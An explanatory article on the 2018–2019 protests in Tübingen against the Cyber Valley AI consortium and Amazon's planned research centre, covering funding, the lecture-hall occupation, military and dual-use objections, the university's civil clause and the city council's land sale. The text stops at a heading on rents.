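# The protests in Tübingen against Cyber Valley and Amazon's research centre, 2018–2019

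## What was Cyber Valley, and how did the protests against it begin?

Cyber Valley is a research consortium for artificial intelligence in south-west Germany. The state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society (a publicly funded German research organisation), the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen and a group of companies founded it in December 2016. Much of it is in Tübingen, a small university town south of Stuttgart, where a local coalition called the Alliance against Cyber Valley began to protest in 2018. The protesters objected to the close ties between a public university and private companies, possible military uses of the research, rising rents and, increasingly, a research centre that Amazon wanted to build in the town. Students occupied a university lecture hall in late 2018. In 2019 Cyber Valley set up a Public Advisory Board to review research proposals, and that November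 the city council approved the sale of a building plot to Amazon.

### The consortium and its money

In *Verkübelt und verkabelt*, the cultural researchers Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik (2023) trace the idea for Cyber Valley, which is older than the name, to plans that the Max Planck Society made around 2008. Those plans led in 2011 to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, with sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart. Tübingen suited the planners because two other Max Planck institutes and several university institutes for biology and neuroscience were already in and around the technology park on the Obere Viehweide, a hill above the town. The new field of intelligent systems borrowed ideas from how the brain works. Its core is machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

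Six companies took part at the start: the carmakers BMW, Daimler and Porsche, the suppliers Bosch and ZF Friedrichshafen, and the engineering firm IAV. Amazon joined in 2017, although the consortium later listed it among the founding partners. The car industry hoped Cyber Valley would help with self-driving vehicles, which managers at BMW, Daimler and ZF all talked about in *Statements der Partner des Cyber Valley*, the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's collection of quotations for the launch. Bernd Engler, the rector of the University of Tübingen, said one could hardly overestimate the project's potential and saw it as a foundation for Germany's economic development in the coming decades.

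The founders wanted to shorten the path from basic research to products by putting researchers, companies and start-ups close together. Companies would help pay for new research groups, which would train doctoral students whom the companies could later hire. Researchers with marketable ideas would found start-ups nearby, with the state's encouragement. The consortium called this an "ecosystem". Marischka and Wetzel (2020) observed in *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz* that university scientists and the start-ups they had founded had offices in the same building in the technology park.

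Marischka and Wetzel, who supported the protest, thought the word made the project sound better than it was. In their reading, the planners expected inventions to come about more or less by themselves once enough clever people, data and venture capital had gathered in one place, and hardly cared which inventions. They also pointed to a 2016 brochure on Vienna by the consulting firm Roland Berger, which recommended a central start-up campus, more involvement of large companies, a "new political mindset", young scientists who found firms, and the mobilising of "unproductive capital". These recommendations do resemble the plans in Tübingen, which makes Cyber Valley look like one instance of a common recipe, but the resemblance is not evidence that anyone in Tübingen worked from the brochure.

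Most of the money was public. In November 2022, the state's science ministry told Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik that Baden-Württemberg had put about 165 million euros into Cyber Valley since 2016 and had set aside another 180 million for future buildings. One such building, Cyber Valley 1, opened in November 2025 (Cyber Valley, 2025). These totals include money from after the protests, so the state had spent less by 2018, but according to Marischka and Wetzel it had promised hundreds of millions from the outset. They put the entry price for each company at between 1.25 and 2 million euros. Seven payments at the top of that range would make 14 million, less than a tenth of the 165 million. The comparison leaves out the companies' spending on their own laboratories, but it explains why opponents talked of public money and private profit.

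### Amazon's announcement

Amazon announced in October 2017 that it would join Cyber Valley, according to *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019), a statement by the University of Tübingen's leadership. Under the terms described in the Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*, the company would open a research centre next to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and create 100 highly skilled jobs there in applied AI research. Like the other industrial partners, it would give 1.25 million euros towards the consortium's research groups. It would also give 420,000 euros a year for the work of doctoral and postdoctoral students at the institute.

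Two of the institute's directors would support the new centre as "Amazon scholars". Bernhard Schölkopf works on how computers can identify cause and effect. Michael Black works on machine vision and had co-founded Body Labs, a New York company that Amazon had just bought. Both continued to direct a publicly funded institute while they worked for Amazon, and the alliance later objected to this. The plans for the centre also grew, and by early 2020 Marischka and Wetzel wrote that it was to have up to 200 employees.

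Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik explain that a large American technology company brought the consortium computing infrastructure, know-how and visibility, and that its presence signalled that the young project was important. The activists saw the company as part of an industry that collects people's data without their knowledge and profits from it. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik call Amazon's plan the concrete trigger of the protests, though about nine months passed between the announcement and the first rally.

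### The first rally

That rally took place on 6 July 2018 under the title "Against the sell-out of the city, the university and knowledge". The organisers had formed the Alliance against Cyber Valley, which describes itself in Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley* as a loose group of activists, always open to newcomers. One of the initiators was Christoph Marischka, co-author of the account above. According to Berliner Gazette's *Christoph Marischka*, he also works at the Information Centre on Militarisation (IMI), a Tübingen peace research and campaign group. Peace groups, including IMI, took part from the beginning, according to *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen* by the pacifist association DFG-VK.

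Junge Welt's *Dokumentiert* (2018), a reprint in a left-wing daily, preserves the call for the rally. The call first complained that politicians, industry and the universities had declared the Neckar valley a "biotope" for artificial intelligence without any public discussion. It then raised concerns about the planned speed of commercial use, on the grounds that current AI research clearly lent itself mainly to surveillance and war. Its examples were trials of face recognition in public places and the border surveillance systems of Atos, a company with a branch in Tübingen. Atos did not belong to the consortium, and its business is weak evidence of what the research groups on the hill were doing. The call ended with Amazon, whose customer data the research was to use, and with the building of laboratories and expensive flats, which it blamed for rising prices in the town.

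The two sides largely agree that there was little public discussion of the project. Marischka and Wetzel write that the townspeople were barely aware of it until the protests began. Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen, says in the Cyber Valley consortium's tenth-anniversary retrospective, *2018* (2026), that the researchers had never tried to tell the public what they did because it had not occurred to them that anyone would want to know.

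Soon after the rally the alliance disrupted an event at which Mayor Boris Palmer and Schölkopf were presenting Cyber Valley. There was no critic on the podium, so the activists shouted questions and read out statements. Marischka and Wetzel count this as the first loud argument between planners and opponents. More rallies followed, which now also called for better basic funding of universities. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik stress that comparatively few residents actively protested, but that they put the subject on the town's agenda and, in the researchers' impression, had a good many sympathisers.

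### The occupation of the Kupferbau

On 29 November 2018, about 200 people, according to DFG-VK, marched through Tübingen under the motto "Science for the people – not for industry, surveillance and war". Immediately afterwards, students occupied a hall in the Kupferbau, the university's central lecture hall building.

The occupation of the Kupferbau probably began on the evening of 29 November, though the sources disagree. That date comes from *BM75* (2018), a resolution of support from the European Students' Union, the umbrella body of Europe's national student unions. The German national union, fzs, had proposed the resolution, but its own version of the text, *Solidarität mit der Besetzung des Kupferbaus in Tübingen*, gives 30 November. Marischka and Wetzel say December, but they agree with DFG-VK that the occupation grew directly out of a march, which DFG-VK dates to 29 November. The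 30th is probably a slip, or perhaps the first full day of the occupation.

The occupiers kept the hall open around the clock. They held workshops, assemblies, panel discussions and lectures critical of artificial intelligence and modern capitalism. Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the university who later became spokesperson of the Public Advisory Board, remembers the occupation as "remarkably civilized and cooperative". There were notes everywhere about what people could and could not do, and there was chess in the afternoons. When Ammicht Quinn needed the room for a lecture on discrimination by algorithms, the occupiers pushed their sleeping bags aside and it went ahead.

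Hennig remembers a more awkward encounter. The professor arrived late one morning to teach, walked over to the protest camp to see what good cause the students were fighting for, and took a few moments to understand that the banners had something to do with him. Hennig suspects the occupiers had not realised that the people they were protesting against taught in the building. When they were invited to come and argue in front of the computer science students, they seemed unprepared. Both recollections come from people with ties to Cyber Valley and appeared more than seven years later in the consortium's own publication, which includes no occupier's memories. Still, the courtesy that Ammicht Quinn describes is believable, since neither the university nor the consortium had much reason to invent it.

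The students also took the protest outside the hall, planting trees on the plot where Amazon wanted to build and dedicating them to human reason, freedom of decision and diversity. According to Marischka and Wetzel, the students disrupted the re-election of the rector, Bernd Engler, as well. Engler, who ran unopposed, still won a third term by a large majority on 10 December (University of Tübingen, *Bernd Engler als Rektor wiedergewählt*, 2018).

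### What the occupiers demanded

On 1 December, two days into the occupation, the students published a list of demands on their blog. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik summarise it in four points. The students wanted a say in the university's decisions ("to share in deciding instead of only being informed"). They wanted better basic funding, which is state money that is not tied to a project. They asked for a strong civil clause, a rule in the university's statutes that commits research and teaching to peaceful purposes. They also wanted openness about research projects, especially those with outside funding.

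A university short of basic funding has to look for outside money, and the opponents feared that whoever paid would then shape the research. If the contracts were not public, students and staff could not judge whether this was happening, and without a vote they could do little about it. The civil clause would limit research regardless of who funded it. Since the July rally, the emphasis had moved from the town to the university. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik also write that the protest's agenda changed with the students' involvement.

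The occupiers put concrete demands in writing, although Ammicht Quinn recalled in 2026 that the protesters "did not formulate any concrete demands" and voiced general concerns and fears instead. Besides their list of 1 December, fzs says they helped write a resolution of the student unions, which the European Students' Union published on 6 December. In the fzs version, the activists do not object to AI research in general but demand a ban on military and surveillance research and the disclosure of all contracts on cooperation with private companies. The version on the European Students' Union's site lacks that sentence. Ammicht Quinn also recalled a main demand, "Amazon not in Tübingen!", and calls for transparency.

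The remark can be read more kindly. Ammicht Quinn adds that the protest raised no concrete problems the university could easily solve, which is true of some of the issues. Basic funding depended on the state government, the land for Amazon belonged to the city, and no rector could control rents. But the university had some influence over its own statutes, its procedures for consulting students and at least some of the contracts it signed, so the excuse applies to perhaps half of the issues.

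### How the university and the mayor responded

The student unions gave moral support from outside, calling on students in the region to join the protest and linking it to a wider campaign against treating education as a commodity. On 7 December the University of Tübingen issued a press release, *Kein Verdrängungswettbewerb durch Cyber Valley* (2018), in which the rector, Engler, accused the opponents of spreading false figures. They had spoken of more than 3,000 new jobs and a fight for housing. Engler called this far from any reality, and expected growth of a few hundred people and at most 500 AI jobs, even if things went very well. He said the core of the project in Tübingen was seven research groups, five at the Max Planck institute and two at the university, along with five new professorships. This was a more modest description than that of two years earlier, when the project was presented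 as the foundation for Germany's economy.

Engler was right about where the large number came from. A city planning paper had given a figure of up to 3,500 jobs for all companies in the technology park, and up to 1,100 of those jobs already existed. The opponents had therefore attributed the whole park's jobs to Cyber Valley. The rector also argued that several thousand specialists could not possibly move to Tübingen, because Germany had fewer than 700 AI scientists with a doctorate. This argument is weaker, because the consortium wanted to recruit worldwide and a research campus also employs engineers and office staff.

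The ceiling of 500 is also hard to reconcile with later plans. Marischka and Wetzel report that, a year later, the plans provided for up to 200 people at Amazon and up to 700 at a Bosch research campus beside it, a total of up to 900 at two partner companies alone. These were planned capacities, not every post would be in AI, and some would go to people who already lived in the town. Even so, residents who worried about rents had better grounds than the press release suggested, though weaker grounds than their own figures implied. The release dealt only with jobs and housing and left the four demands of 1 December unaddressed.

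Palmer, the mayor, was blunter. In a report in The Hindu, which survives as a repost in Chinmaya IAS's *The Valley of AI draws the ire of students*, Maximillian Jan, a 23-year-old political science student among the occupiers, wanted no militarisation of the university or the city. Palmer saw "fundamentalist resistance" at work, denied any link to militarisation, and called the idea that research must never bring commercial benefits absurd. He was answering the most sweeping version of the students' case. The students in the report opposed the commercialisation of research, but the demands of 1 December were for openness about outside funding, not for the university to refuse it.

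The university's leadership eventually agreed to a public debate, in which Engler and two computer science professors argued with representatives of the alliance in a packed lecture hall. Marischka and Wetzel, who are critical of the rector, write that the two sides met there as equals for the first time. It is therefore hard to accept without qualification DFG-VK's claim that the heads of the city and university met the criticism with either silence or slander. Hennig remembers December 2018 and January 2019 as very stressful, with colleagues from doctoral students to professors defending their work in public, often before hostile audiences. Hennig is nonetheless grateful for the experience, and thinks its most interesting effect was on the computer science students, most of whom had been indifferent. Many began to take an interest once they had to choose between their professors and friends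 in other departments.

### The end of the occupation and the rally of February 2019

No source gives the date the students left the hall, but they probably left in the second half of December. According to Cyber Valley's retrospective, the occupation lasted a matter of days, from the end of November to the beginning of December. Marischka and Wetzel say that lectures went on in the hall until shortly before Christmas, and DFG-VK also speaks of weeks. The longer span fits the other evidence better. The European Students' Union was still urging students to join on 6 December, and Marischka and Wetzel count the disruption of the rector's election on 10 December among the protests that grew out of work in the hall.

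There seems to have been only one occupation. DFG-VK, Marischka and Wetzel, Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, and Cyber Valley each describe a single one, and none mentions a return to the hall. The students held one hall in the Kupferbau, and teaching continued in the rest of the building and once in the hall itself. Hennig speaks of finding "the building occupied", and The Hindu's reporter also describes an occupied university building, but Hennig had come to lecture there and Ammicht Quinn did give a lecture there.

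In February 2019 the alliance held another rally, where speakers called on the university, among other things, to extend its civil clause to the technology park, and so to the whole of Cyber Valley. This went further than the demand of 1 December because it would have bound the companies and Max Planck institutes on the hill as well as the university. At Easter the alliance sent a delegation to the peace march in Stuttgart to make the same connection between AI research and armament. DFG-VK recalls that the protests then turned increasingly to Amazon and the plot of city land it wanted to buy.

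## How well founded were the objections to military and company ties?

On 6 July 2018, the day of the first rally, IMI published a long statement of the military objection. In *Das Cyber Valley in Tübingen und die Transformation zum Rüstungsstandort*, Marischka (2018) predicted that if Cyber Valley grew as planned, the region would become a centre of the arms industry, whatever the people involved intended. Opponents later also objected to who owned the research and who paid the scientists. The researchers, the university and the consortium answered most of these points in the local press or on their websites.

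### Dual use

Machine vision, a speciality of the Tübingen researchers, links cameras and other sensors to algorithms that recognise shapes, movements and whole situations and determine what to do next. Self-driving cars need this ability, and as DFG-VK points out, so do drones, combat robots and any other autonomous weapons. Specialists call technology with both civilian and military applications "dual use".

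Since the same holds for many useful technologies, the opponents needed two further premises. The first was that the armed forces wanted this research in particular. Marischka cited Katrin Suder, a former state secretary in the German defence ministry, who said in 2018 that whoever developed the best AI would have an advantage in defence or even in attack. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, had set up an office in 2017 to look for useful technology among start-ups. DFG-VK also quotes a position paper by the army's development office, which describes dual-use products and the latest civilian research as the key to affordable systems. The second premise was that Cyber Valley wanted to turn research into products quickly, with no rule about who might use them, so a military application could appear before anyone had discussed it.

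Marischka's local evidence was weaker. Researchers in Tübingen had worked for years on how drones land, plan routes and fly in swarms, but he conceded that their interest was probably scientific and commercial. He also pointed to a start-up centre that opened in April 2018 at the technology park's other site, in Reutlingen. Its partners included Airbus Defence and Space and the German Aerospace Center, both of which work for the Bundeswehr. However, the start-up centre was for space technology and did not belong to Cyber Valley.

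The consortium's spokespeople replied in the local newspaper, the Schwäbisches Tagblatt, twelve days after the rally. *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste* (Marischka 2020) quotes the exchange. Asked whether the research could be misused for military purposes, the research coordinator Matthias Tröndle said there were no projects at all "in this direction". Cyber Valley's coordinator, Tamara Almeyda, said they did no military research and many of the scientists campaigned against it. The newspaper's editor had already dismissed Marischka's analysis as scaremongering, writing that basic research was basic research and that a bread knife remained a bread knife even if somebody used it to kill.

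According to the *Frequently asked questions* on the consortium's website, there is no military research at Cyber Valley, but the results of basic research are usually unpredictable and can often serve destructive purposes as well as useful ones. The page says that its researchers therefore take part in ethical debates and, for example, oppose autonomous weapons. The university's website had much the same passage by May 2020. Cyber Valley and the university thus both accept the first premise of the dual-use argument, which Tröndle had dismissed.

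Marischka complained that the critics had hardly ever alleged actual arms research and that their opponents attributed the claim to them in order to reject it. This is mostly fair, although an article about a "transformation into an arms location" makes the misunderstanding easy. According to Marischka's *Cyber Valley*, the alliance asked in July 2018 that no public support go to projects that aimed to put new technology into practice quickly without public discussion and an assessment of the consequences. The bread knife comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban machine vision, but it doesn't address this request. Neither the editor nor the spokespeople explained why the request would be unreasonable.

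Almeyda also argued that Europe should not leave the development of AI to the Americans and the Chinese. Supporters of the project often made this argument, but it was in tension with the assurances about peaceful research, because Suder and other defence politicians used the same international race to justify military AI.

The critics had no example of a research result from Tübingen that had been used in a weapon. DFG-VK writes that nobody in Cyber Valley builds or develops rifles, missiles or tanks, and that final proof of military use will come only when it is too late to prevent it. That is a reasonable ground for precaution, but it is not evidence that military use had occurred, and the prediction about the region remained unconfirmed.

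### The partners' military business

Three of the companies in the consortium also supplied armed forces or intelligence services. According to DFG-VK, ZF Friedrichshafen was an important supplier to Germany's two big tank makers, Rheinmetall and Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, and Daimler sold military trucks and armoured off-road vehicles to the Bundeswehr and other armies around the world. The opponents reasoned that these companies had joined to use the research and were free to use it in all their products, so some of it would reach the military ones.

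The case against Amazon was the most detailed. Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI, 2018) reported that the company had provided servers and cloud services to the CIA since 2013 under a $600 million contract. It was bidding for JEDI, a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion to supply cloud computing to the Pentagon. It also sold police Rekognition, face recognition software that it advertised as able to identify up to 100 faces in one picture. Amazon employees had protested against such sales in an open letter. A vice-president of the cloud division replied that the company's support for the US government was unshakeable.

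IMI thought it very likely that Amazon would win the JEDI contract, but the Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022 it divided a successor contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so Amazon became one of its main cloud suppliers. IMI also wrote that Amazon had set itself no red lines. This became less true in June 2020, when the company suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. It extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021.

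Cyber Valley's spokespeople answered in 2018 that the consortium was distinct from its member firms, which made their own decisions. They said its scientists did free basic research and were not the companies' "extended development department". Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, told the Schwäbisches Tagblatt that the members did not support any military use of AI. Marischka called this dishonest, given ZF's business. But a tank part is not military AI, so Herbrich's statement could have been literally true of ZF. The statement is much harder to defend for Amazon, which was then bidding to supply the Pentagon with cloud services that, according to the alliance, would bring machine learning into military data processing.

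The distinction between the consortium and its members has some merit. Amazon's contract to store files for the CIA is weak evidence of what a doctoral student in Tübingen works on. *Cyber Valley* (Marischka 2020), a book on the project, reports that the German federal police kept their body-camera recordings on Amazon's servers. This is also weak evidence, because storing video does not require new research in machine vision.

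However, there was a closer link through Amazon Web Services, the division that served the CIA and sold Rekognition. According to IMI, Amazon itself said it wanted to study visual data processing in Tübingen to improve Amazon Web Services, among other things. The opponents did not show that anything from Tübingen went into the CIA work or Rekognition, but Amazon's stated aim gave them reason to think it might. The spokespeople's answer also fits poorly with the consortium's aim of bringing researchers and companies closer together.

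### Patents and secret contracts

DFG-VK argues that the public paid most of the costs, but companies and start-ups could patent the results, and the public then lost access to them. It also says the partners kept their contracts secret despite announcements that they would be open, and admits that its own account of the terms is therefore conjecture.

The companies provided a small share of Cyber Valley's funding. They gave the research groups a total of 7.5 million euros for 2018 to 2022, and Bosch and Daimler each paid for a professorship. Cyber Valley puts the investment of all partners together at 165 million euros, but the state's science ministry later gave the same figure for the state alone. Whichever is correct, the 7.5 million is less than five per cent of the total. Marischka had reported in 2018 that industry intended to roughly match the state's first 50 million euros. It could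 have come near that figure only if the companies' spending on themselves is included.

On patents, Cyber Valley replies that an invention belongs to the researchers who made it or to their institution. Ideally, the inventors start a company. If they do not want to, the partner companies can apply to use an invention paid for by the Research Fund for a customary licence fee. The scientists work for the Max Planck Society or a university, and the German constitution guarantees their freedom of research.

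If the contracts match this description, the opponents were wrong to suggest that partner companies could take the results and patent them. Their objection about start-ups was better founded, because Cyber Valley openly prefers that inventors turn publicly funded discoveries into private companies, which larger companies can then buy. According to IMI, Amazon had paid between 50 and 100 million dollars for Michael Black's firm Body Labs. The profits are private, although the state government considered this a good way to get ideas into use.

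The reply does not resolve the separate problem of secrecy, because a summary on a website does not show the full terms of the contracts. The licensing rule covers inventions from the Research Fund, but Amazon's yearly payments to the Max Planck institute were separate from that fund. The partners could easily have settled most of this argument by publishing the agreements, with trade secrets blacked out if necessary, and suspicion became more reasonable the longer they kept the agreements secret.

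### The directors and Amazon

DFG-VK objects that the institute directors Schölkopf and Black were on the payroll of the German state and Amazon at the same time, and calls them "bought-in scientists". The partners had publicly announced the directors' work as Amazon scholars in 2017. Amazon scholars work part-time for the company and keep their main academic posts. DFG-VK does not give the directors' hours or pay, or say who would own ideas they had while working for Amazon.

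The opponents inferred that people with two employers would serve the interests of both. Cyber Valley's general answer is that science thrives on close exchange with companies that do ambitious research of their own, and that its scientists are as free as any others in Germany. That freedom consists of rights against the state, so it does not address the worry about a second employer whom the directors had chosen themselves.

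Nobody showed that either director had bent a decision at the institute in Amazon's favour. Marischka went further in his book and treated the enthusiasm of the rector, the Max Planck Society and the scientists for machine learning in medicine, nursing and farming as a sign that they already represented industry's interests. This is unconvincing, since a scientist can believe that machine learning will help doctors without being paid to. There was still a conflict of interest, though a more ordinary one. When Schölkopf appeared beside the mayor to present Cyber Valley to the public, he headed a public institute and also worked for Amazon, which wanted to build next door. Clear rules on when a director had to stand aside would have been a better answer than a reference to the constitution.

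### The civil clause

Both sides appealed to the University of Tübingen's civil clause, a single sentence stating that teaching, research and study at the university "should serve peaceful purposes, enrich the coexistence of peoples" and take place "in awareness of the preservation of the natural foundations of life". According to the university, the academic senate adopted the clause in January 2010 after students had demanded it, and the state government approved it that September. The wording is the same in the university's 2018 and 2023 statutes.

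The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, counts about 60 German higher education institutions with civil clauses. The civil rights organisation Humanistische Union defines a civil clause as a commitment that a university makes to itself (*Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten*, 2014), so Tübingen's applies to the university and the people who work and study there. Tübingen's clause is also weak, because it uses the verb "should", stands in the preamble, and provides for no inspections or penalties.

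A survey by IMI (2013) shows that other universities had gone further. Bremen asked its members to refuse topics and money that could serve armament. Dortmund ruled out projects with a recognisable military purpose, and its model contract required clients to use the results only for civilian purposes. Göttingen wanted researchers to report such projects and the senate to receive an annual account. For 2013, the defence ministry had budgeted 66,000 euros for military medical research at the University of Tübingen, from a fund reserved for work of "predominantly military interest". Medicine for soldiers may count as a peaceful purpose, but the clause would then exclude very little.

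Protesters wanted to extend the clause to the technology park because the Max Planck institutes there are legally separate from the university and follow the Max Planck Society's own rules on the risks of research. The companies there are also separate, and a university senate cannot bind them. The city could have tried to, because it owned building land in the park. In October 2019 the Left party's group on the city council proposed applying the clause to a plot that Bosch wanted, as one of several conditions. According to Marischka and Wetzel, Mayor Palmer answered that the conditions would immediately end Bosch's plans.

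Cyber Valley's spokespeople said in 2018 that a civil clause was well meant but hard to interpret, both practically and legally. They had a point, since someone would have had to decide whether a camera system for lorries was civilian if the same company also sold lorries to the army. But the consortium could hardly rely on this objection while its website named the civil clause as one of two reasons why military research was "clearly excluded". The clause also did not bind the University of Stuttgart, the other university in the consortium.

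### The IARPA project

In spring 2020, after the council had approved the sale to Amazon, IMI found a case to test these assurances. A Cyber Valley research group listed IARPA, the joint research agency of the US intelligence services, among its funders. Marischka published a first article in April and the longer study quoted above on 15 May.

The money came from an IARPA programme called MICrONS, which aimed to "reverse-engineer" part of the brain. A small child may learn what a dog looks like from seeing just one, while a machine typically needs thousands of pictures. To find out why, the scientists recorded and mapped the activity of a tiny piece of mouse visual cortex with about 100,000 nerve cells and a billion connections. They hoped to derive better algorithms for artificial neural networks from the data.

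Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine in Houston led one of the three teams IARPA chose, and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen took part. Bethge's website listed IARPA funding from 2015. Fabian Sinz, who had worked in Tolias's laboratory, came to Tübingen in 2018 to lead a Cyber Valley group at the university. He named the same programme as a source of funds. His group also had a research award from Amazon Web Services for a large model of the mouse visual cortex.

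Marischka quotes replies by Sinz and the university from a regional newspaper, the Reutlinger General-Anzeiger. Sinz called the work "free basic research", said he had no interest in working for the intelligence services, and pointed out that Tübingen was only one partner in a project awarded to Houston. He added that the results had always been freely available and that the group did nothing he could not put on the internet. The university said it had examined the project before the funding began and found it unobjectionable, and that the results were not directly usable for intelligence or military purposes. Its press spokesman, Karl Rijkhoek, went further and said that "nothing" in the project was usable by an intelligence service.

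IARPA's own material contradicts Rijkhoek's claim. At a presentation for applicants in 2014, the agency said twice that this was applied research for the intelligence community. It asked the teams to break a complex scene down into its objects and events, partly because this had many uses in intelligence work. Open publication is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it makes the results available to everyone, including intelligence services.

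It is less clear whether the researchers were entirely free to publish. According to the 2014 presentation, teams normally had to submit papers to IARPA before publication, and the agency could object. Sinz's group said on its website that it chose what, when and where to publish. Both may be true, since IARPA allowed exceptions, and the group did publish a good deal.

The study proves less about Cyber Valley than its subtitle, a question about a "military-research-industrial complex", suggests. It shows what the funder hoped for, but does not trace any finding from Tübingen into a surveillance system or a weapon. Mapping the visual cortex of a mouse is basic research by any ordinary standard. Marischka also infers that leading figures in Cyber Valley must have known about the funding by 2018. This is likely, given how closely the scientists had worked together, but the study contains no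 document that proves it. If they did know, Tröndle's flat denial that summer was at best careless.

The civil clause applied because both Bethge and Sinz worked at the university. Whether they broke it depends on whose purpose counts. The scientists wanted to understand vision, which is peaceful, while IARPA wanted an advantage for US intelligence. The university would have had a hard time defending the grant under Bremen's wording, but its own clause let it settle the matter by examining and approving the project.

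Members of the Left party in the federal parliament asked the government whether such an internal check was enough. In its reply of June 2020, *Engagement ausländischer Geheimdienste beim Cyber Valley bei Tübingen*, the government described abstract dangers of a foreign intelligence service taking part in university research, including leaks, sabotage and influence over the findings. It did not judge the project itself. Universities were responsible for their own research and for following their own civil clauses, under the supervision of the states. Extending Tübingen's clause to the rest of the hill would have made no difference here, because it already covered the project. The occupiers' earlier demand for a stronger clause was more relevant to the problem.

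## Why did the city council approve the land for Amazon's centre?

The city of Tübingen owned the building plot that Amazon wanted, so the city council could have refused to sell it, although the city had no control over research grants or the university's contracts. The council came close to refusing, but on 14 November 2019 it approved the sale with 22 of a possible 41 votes. According to Mayor Palmer, the majority thought that a refusal would harm Cyber Valley without changing anything about Amazon.

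### From the option to the vote

The plot was building field 13 in Friedrich-Miescher-Straße, beside the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Amazon had an option on it, meaning that the city reserved the land for the company for a limited time before any sale. Universitätsstadt Tübingen's *Amtliche Bekanntmachung vom 15. Dezember 2018*, a notice from the city administration, lists an extension of the option on the council's agenda for 20 December 2018, around the end of the Kupferbau occupation. The notice was published before the meeting, so it does not record the outcome, but the council presumably agreed, since the plans went ahead.

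Tübingen then elected a new council on 26 May 2019. According to the official result in Universitätsstadt Tübingen's *Bekanntmachung des Ergebnisses der Wahl des Gemeinderates und der Wahl der Ortschaftsräte* (2019), the Greens' list won 14 of the 40 seats. The Social Democrats (SPD) and a local voters' association, the Tübinger Liste, won six each, the Christian Democrats (CDU) five, the Left four and the liberal FDP two. Two small lists won the other three seats. The mayor also has a vote on the council, which brings the total to 41 votes.

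The new council had the sale of a plot in the technology park on its agenda as early as 23 July, but Universitätsstadt Tübingen's *Amtliche Bekanntmachung vom 20. Juli 2019* does not name the buyer, and it may have been another company. The planning committee probably discussed Amazon on 7 November 2019, a week before the vote. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik date the Greens' speeches in that committee to 7 November 2018, but the year looks like a mistake, because they refer readers to the speeches for more about the Public Advisory Board, which did not exist in 2018. Universitätsstadt Tübingen's *Öffentliche Auslegung der 1. Änderung des Bebauungsplanes* (2019) also confirms that the committee met on 7 November 2019.

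The figure of 22 votes comes from *Neujahrsrede von Oberbürgermeister Boris Palmer* (Palmer, 2020), the mayor's speech at the city's New Year reception. He said that most council groups had split, but he did not say how each group voted or how many members voted no, abstained or stayed away.

Judging by the election result, the SPD, the Tübinger Liste, the CDU and the FDP would have had 20 votes if all their members had voted with the mayor. At least two more votes must have come from the Greens, the Left or the small lists. The number was probably higher, because if most groups split, some members of those four must not have voted with the mayor. Most of the additional votes probably came from the Greens, who were the largest group on the council and could have stopped the sale by voting together against it.

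### Who bought the plot

Palmer, DFG-VK, and Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik have all described the deal as a sale to Amazon. But Amazon (2019) said in a press release two weeks after the vote that the council had approved the sale to a developer, who would put up a building by 2021 and lease it to Amazon.

Amazon's version is probably accurate. It is more specific, and the company had no obvious reason to invent a landlord. "Selling to Amazon" is also natural shorthand for selling land on which someone else will build for Amazon. The difference hardly mattered to the protesters, who objected to Amazon's presence rather than its ownership of the land.

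Neither Palmer nor Amazon mentioned the price. Amazon said the plans for the building followed the city's requirements as well as those of its own research teams, which is the nearest thing to a condition. The building was to have a café, an event space and a co-working area, all open to the public. These are small concessions compared with what the opponents wanted. It is unclear whether the city also secured something more useful, such as a right to buy the land back if Amazon left.

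### "Amazon is not a good neighbour"

In 2019 the alliance ran a campaign called "Amazon ist kein guter Nachbar!" (Amazon is not a good neighbour). The name closely resembles "Google ist kein guter Nachbar", the slogan of a campaign in the Berlin district of Kreuzberg. Nowak writes in *Lieber Kiezleben als Webtech-Urbanismus* (2019) that the Berlin campaigners had kept Google out of Kreuzberg, at least for the time being, so the activists in Tübingen had an encouraging precedent.

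Campaigners criticised Amazon for its military and police customers, among several other complaints about the company. According to DFG-VK, activists set up information stalls in the town centre and performed street theatre, and a clown with slogans on a suitcase went round the town festival. On 10 October 2019 they marched from the south bank of the Neckar through the old town to the market square, where they gave speeches, sang and talked to passers-by. The council was meeting in the town hall at the time, and DFG-VK complains that only the Left's councillors came out to speak to them.

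Many residents seem to have shared the campaign's view, whether or not it had persuaded them. Palmer cited a survey by the Reutlinger General-Anzeiger in which 74 per cent rejected Amazon's arrival because the company did not suit Tübingen. He did not say how the survey was done, and if the newspaper simply invited its readers to respond, the most annoyed were probably the ones who did. But Palmer, who had good reason to play the figure down, treated it as a sign of a serious rift between the townspeople and their council. Another local paper, the Tübinger Wochenblatt, wrote that the 22 had certainly not voted in the citizens' interest. Palmer called this accusation baseless.

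His speech also listed the arguments councillors had made against Amazon. They said the company competed unfairly with local shops, avoided nearly all taxes and had too much market power. Most of its jobs were badly paid and not covered by a collective agreement. It also helped to empty town centres, clogged the streets with delivery vans and interfered in local politics in the United States. Palmer called all of this "undeniably" correct. These criticisms were about Amazon as a retailer and had little to do with artificial intelligence. A year earlier he had accused the students in the Kupferbau of fundamentalism, so either the opponents now had better arguments or he found these ones easier to accept.

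### Would the centre raise rents?

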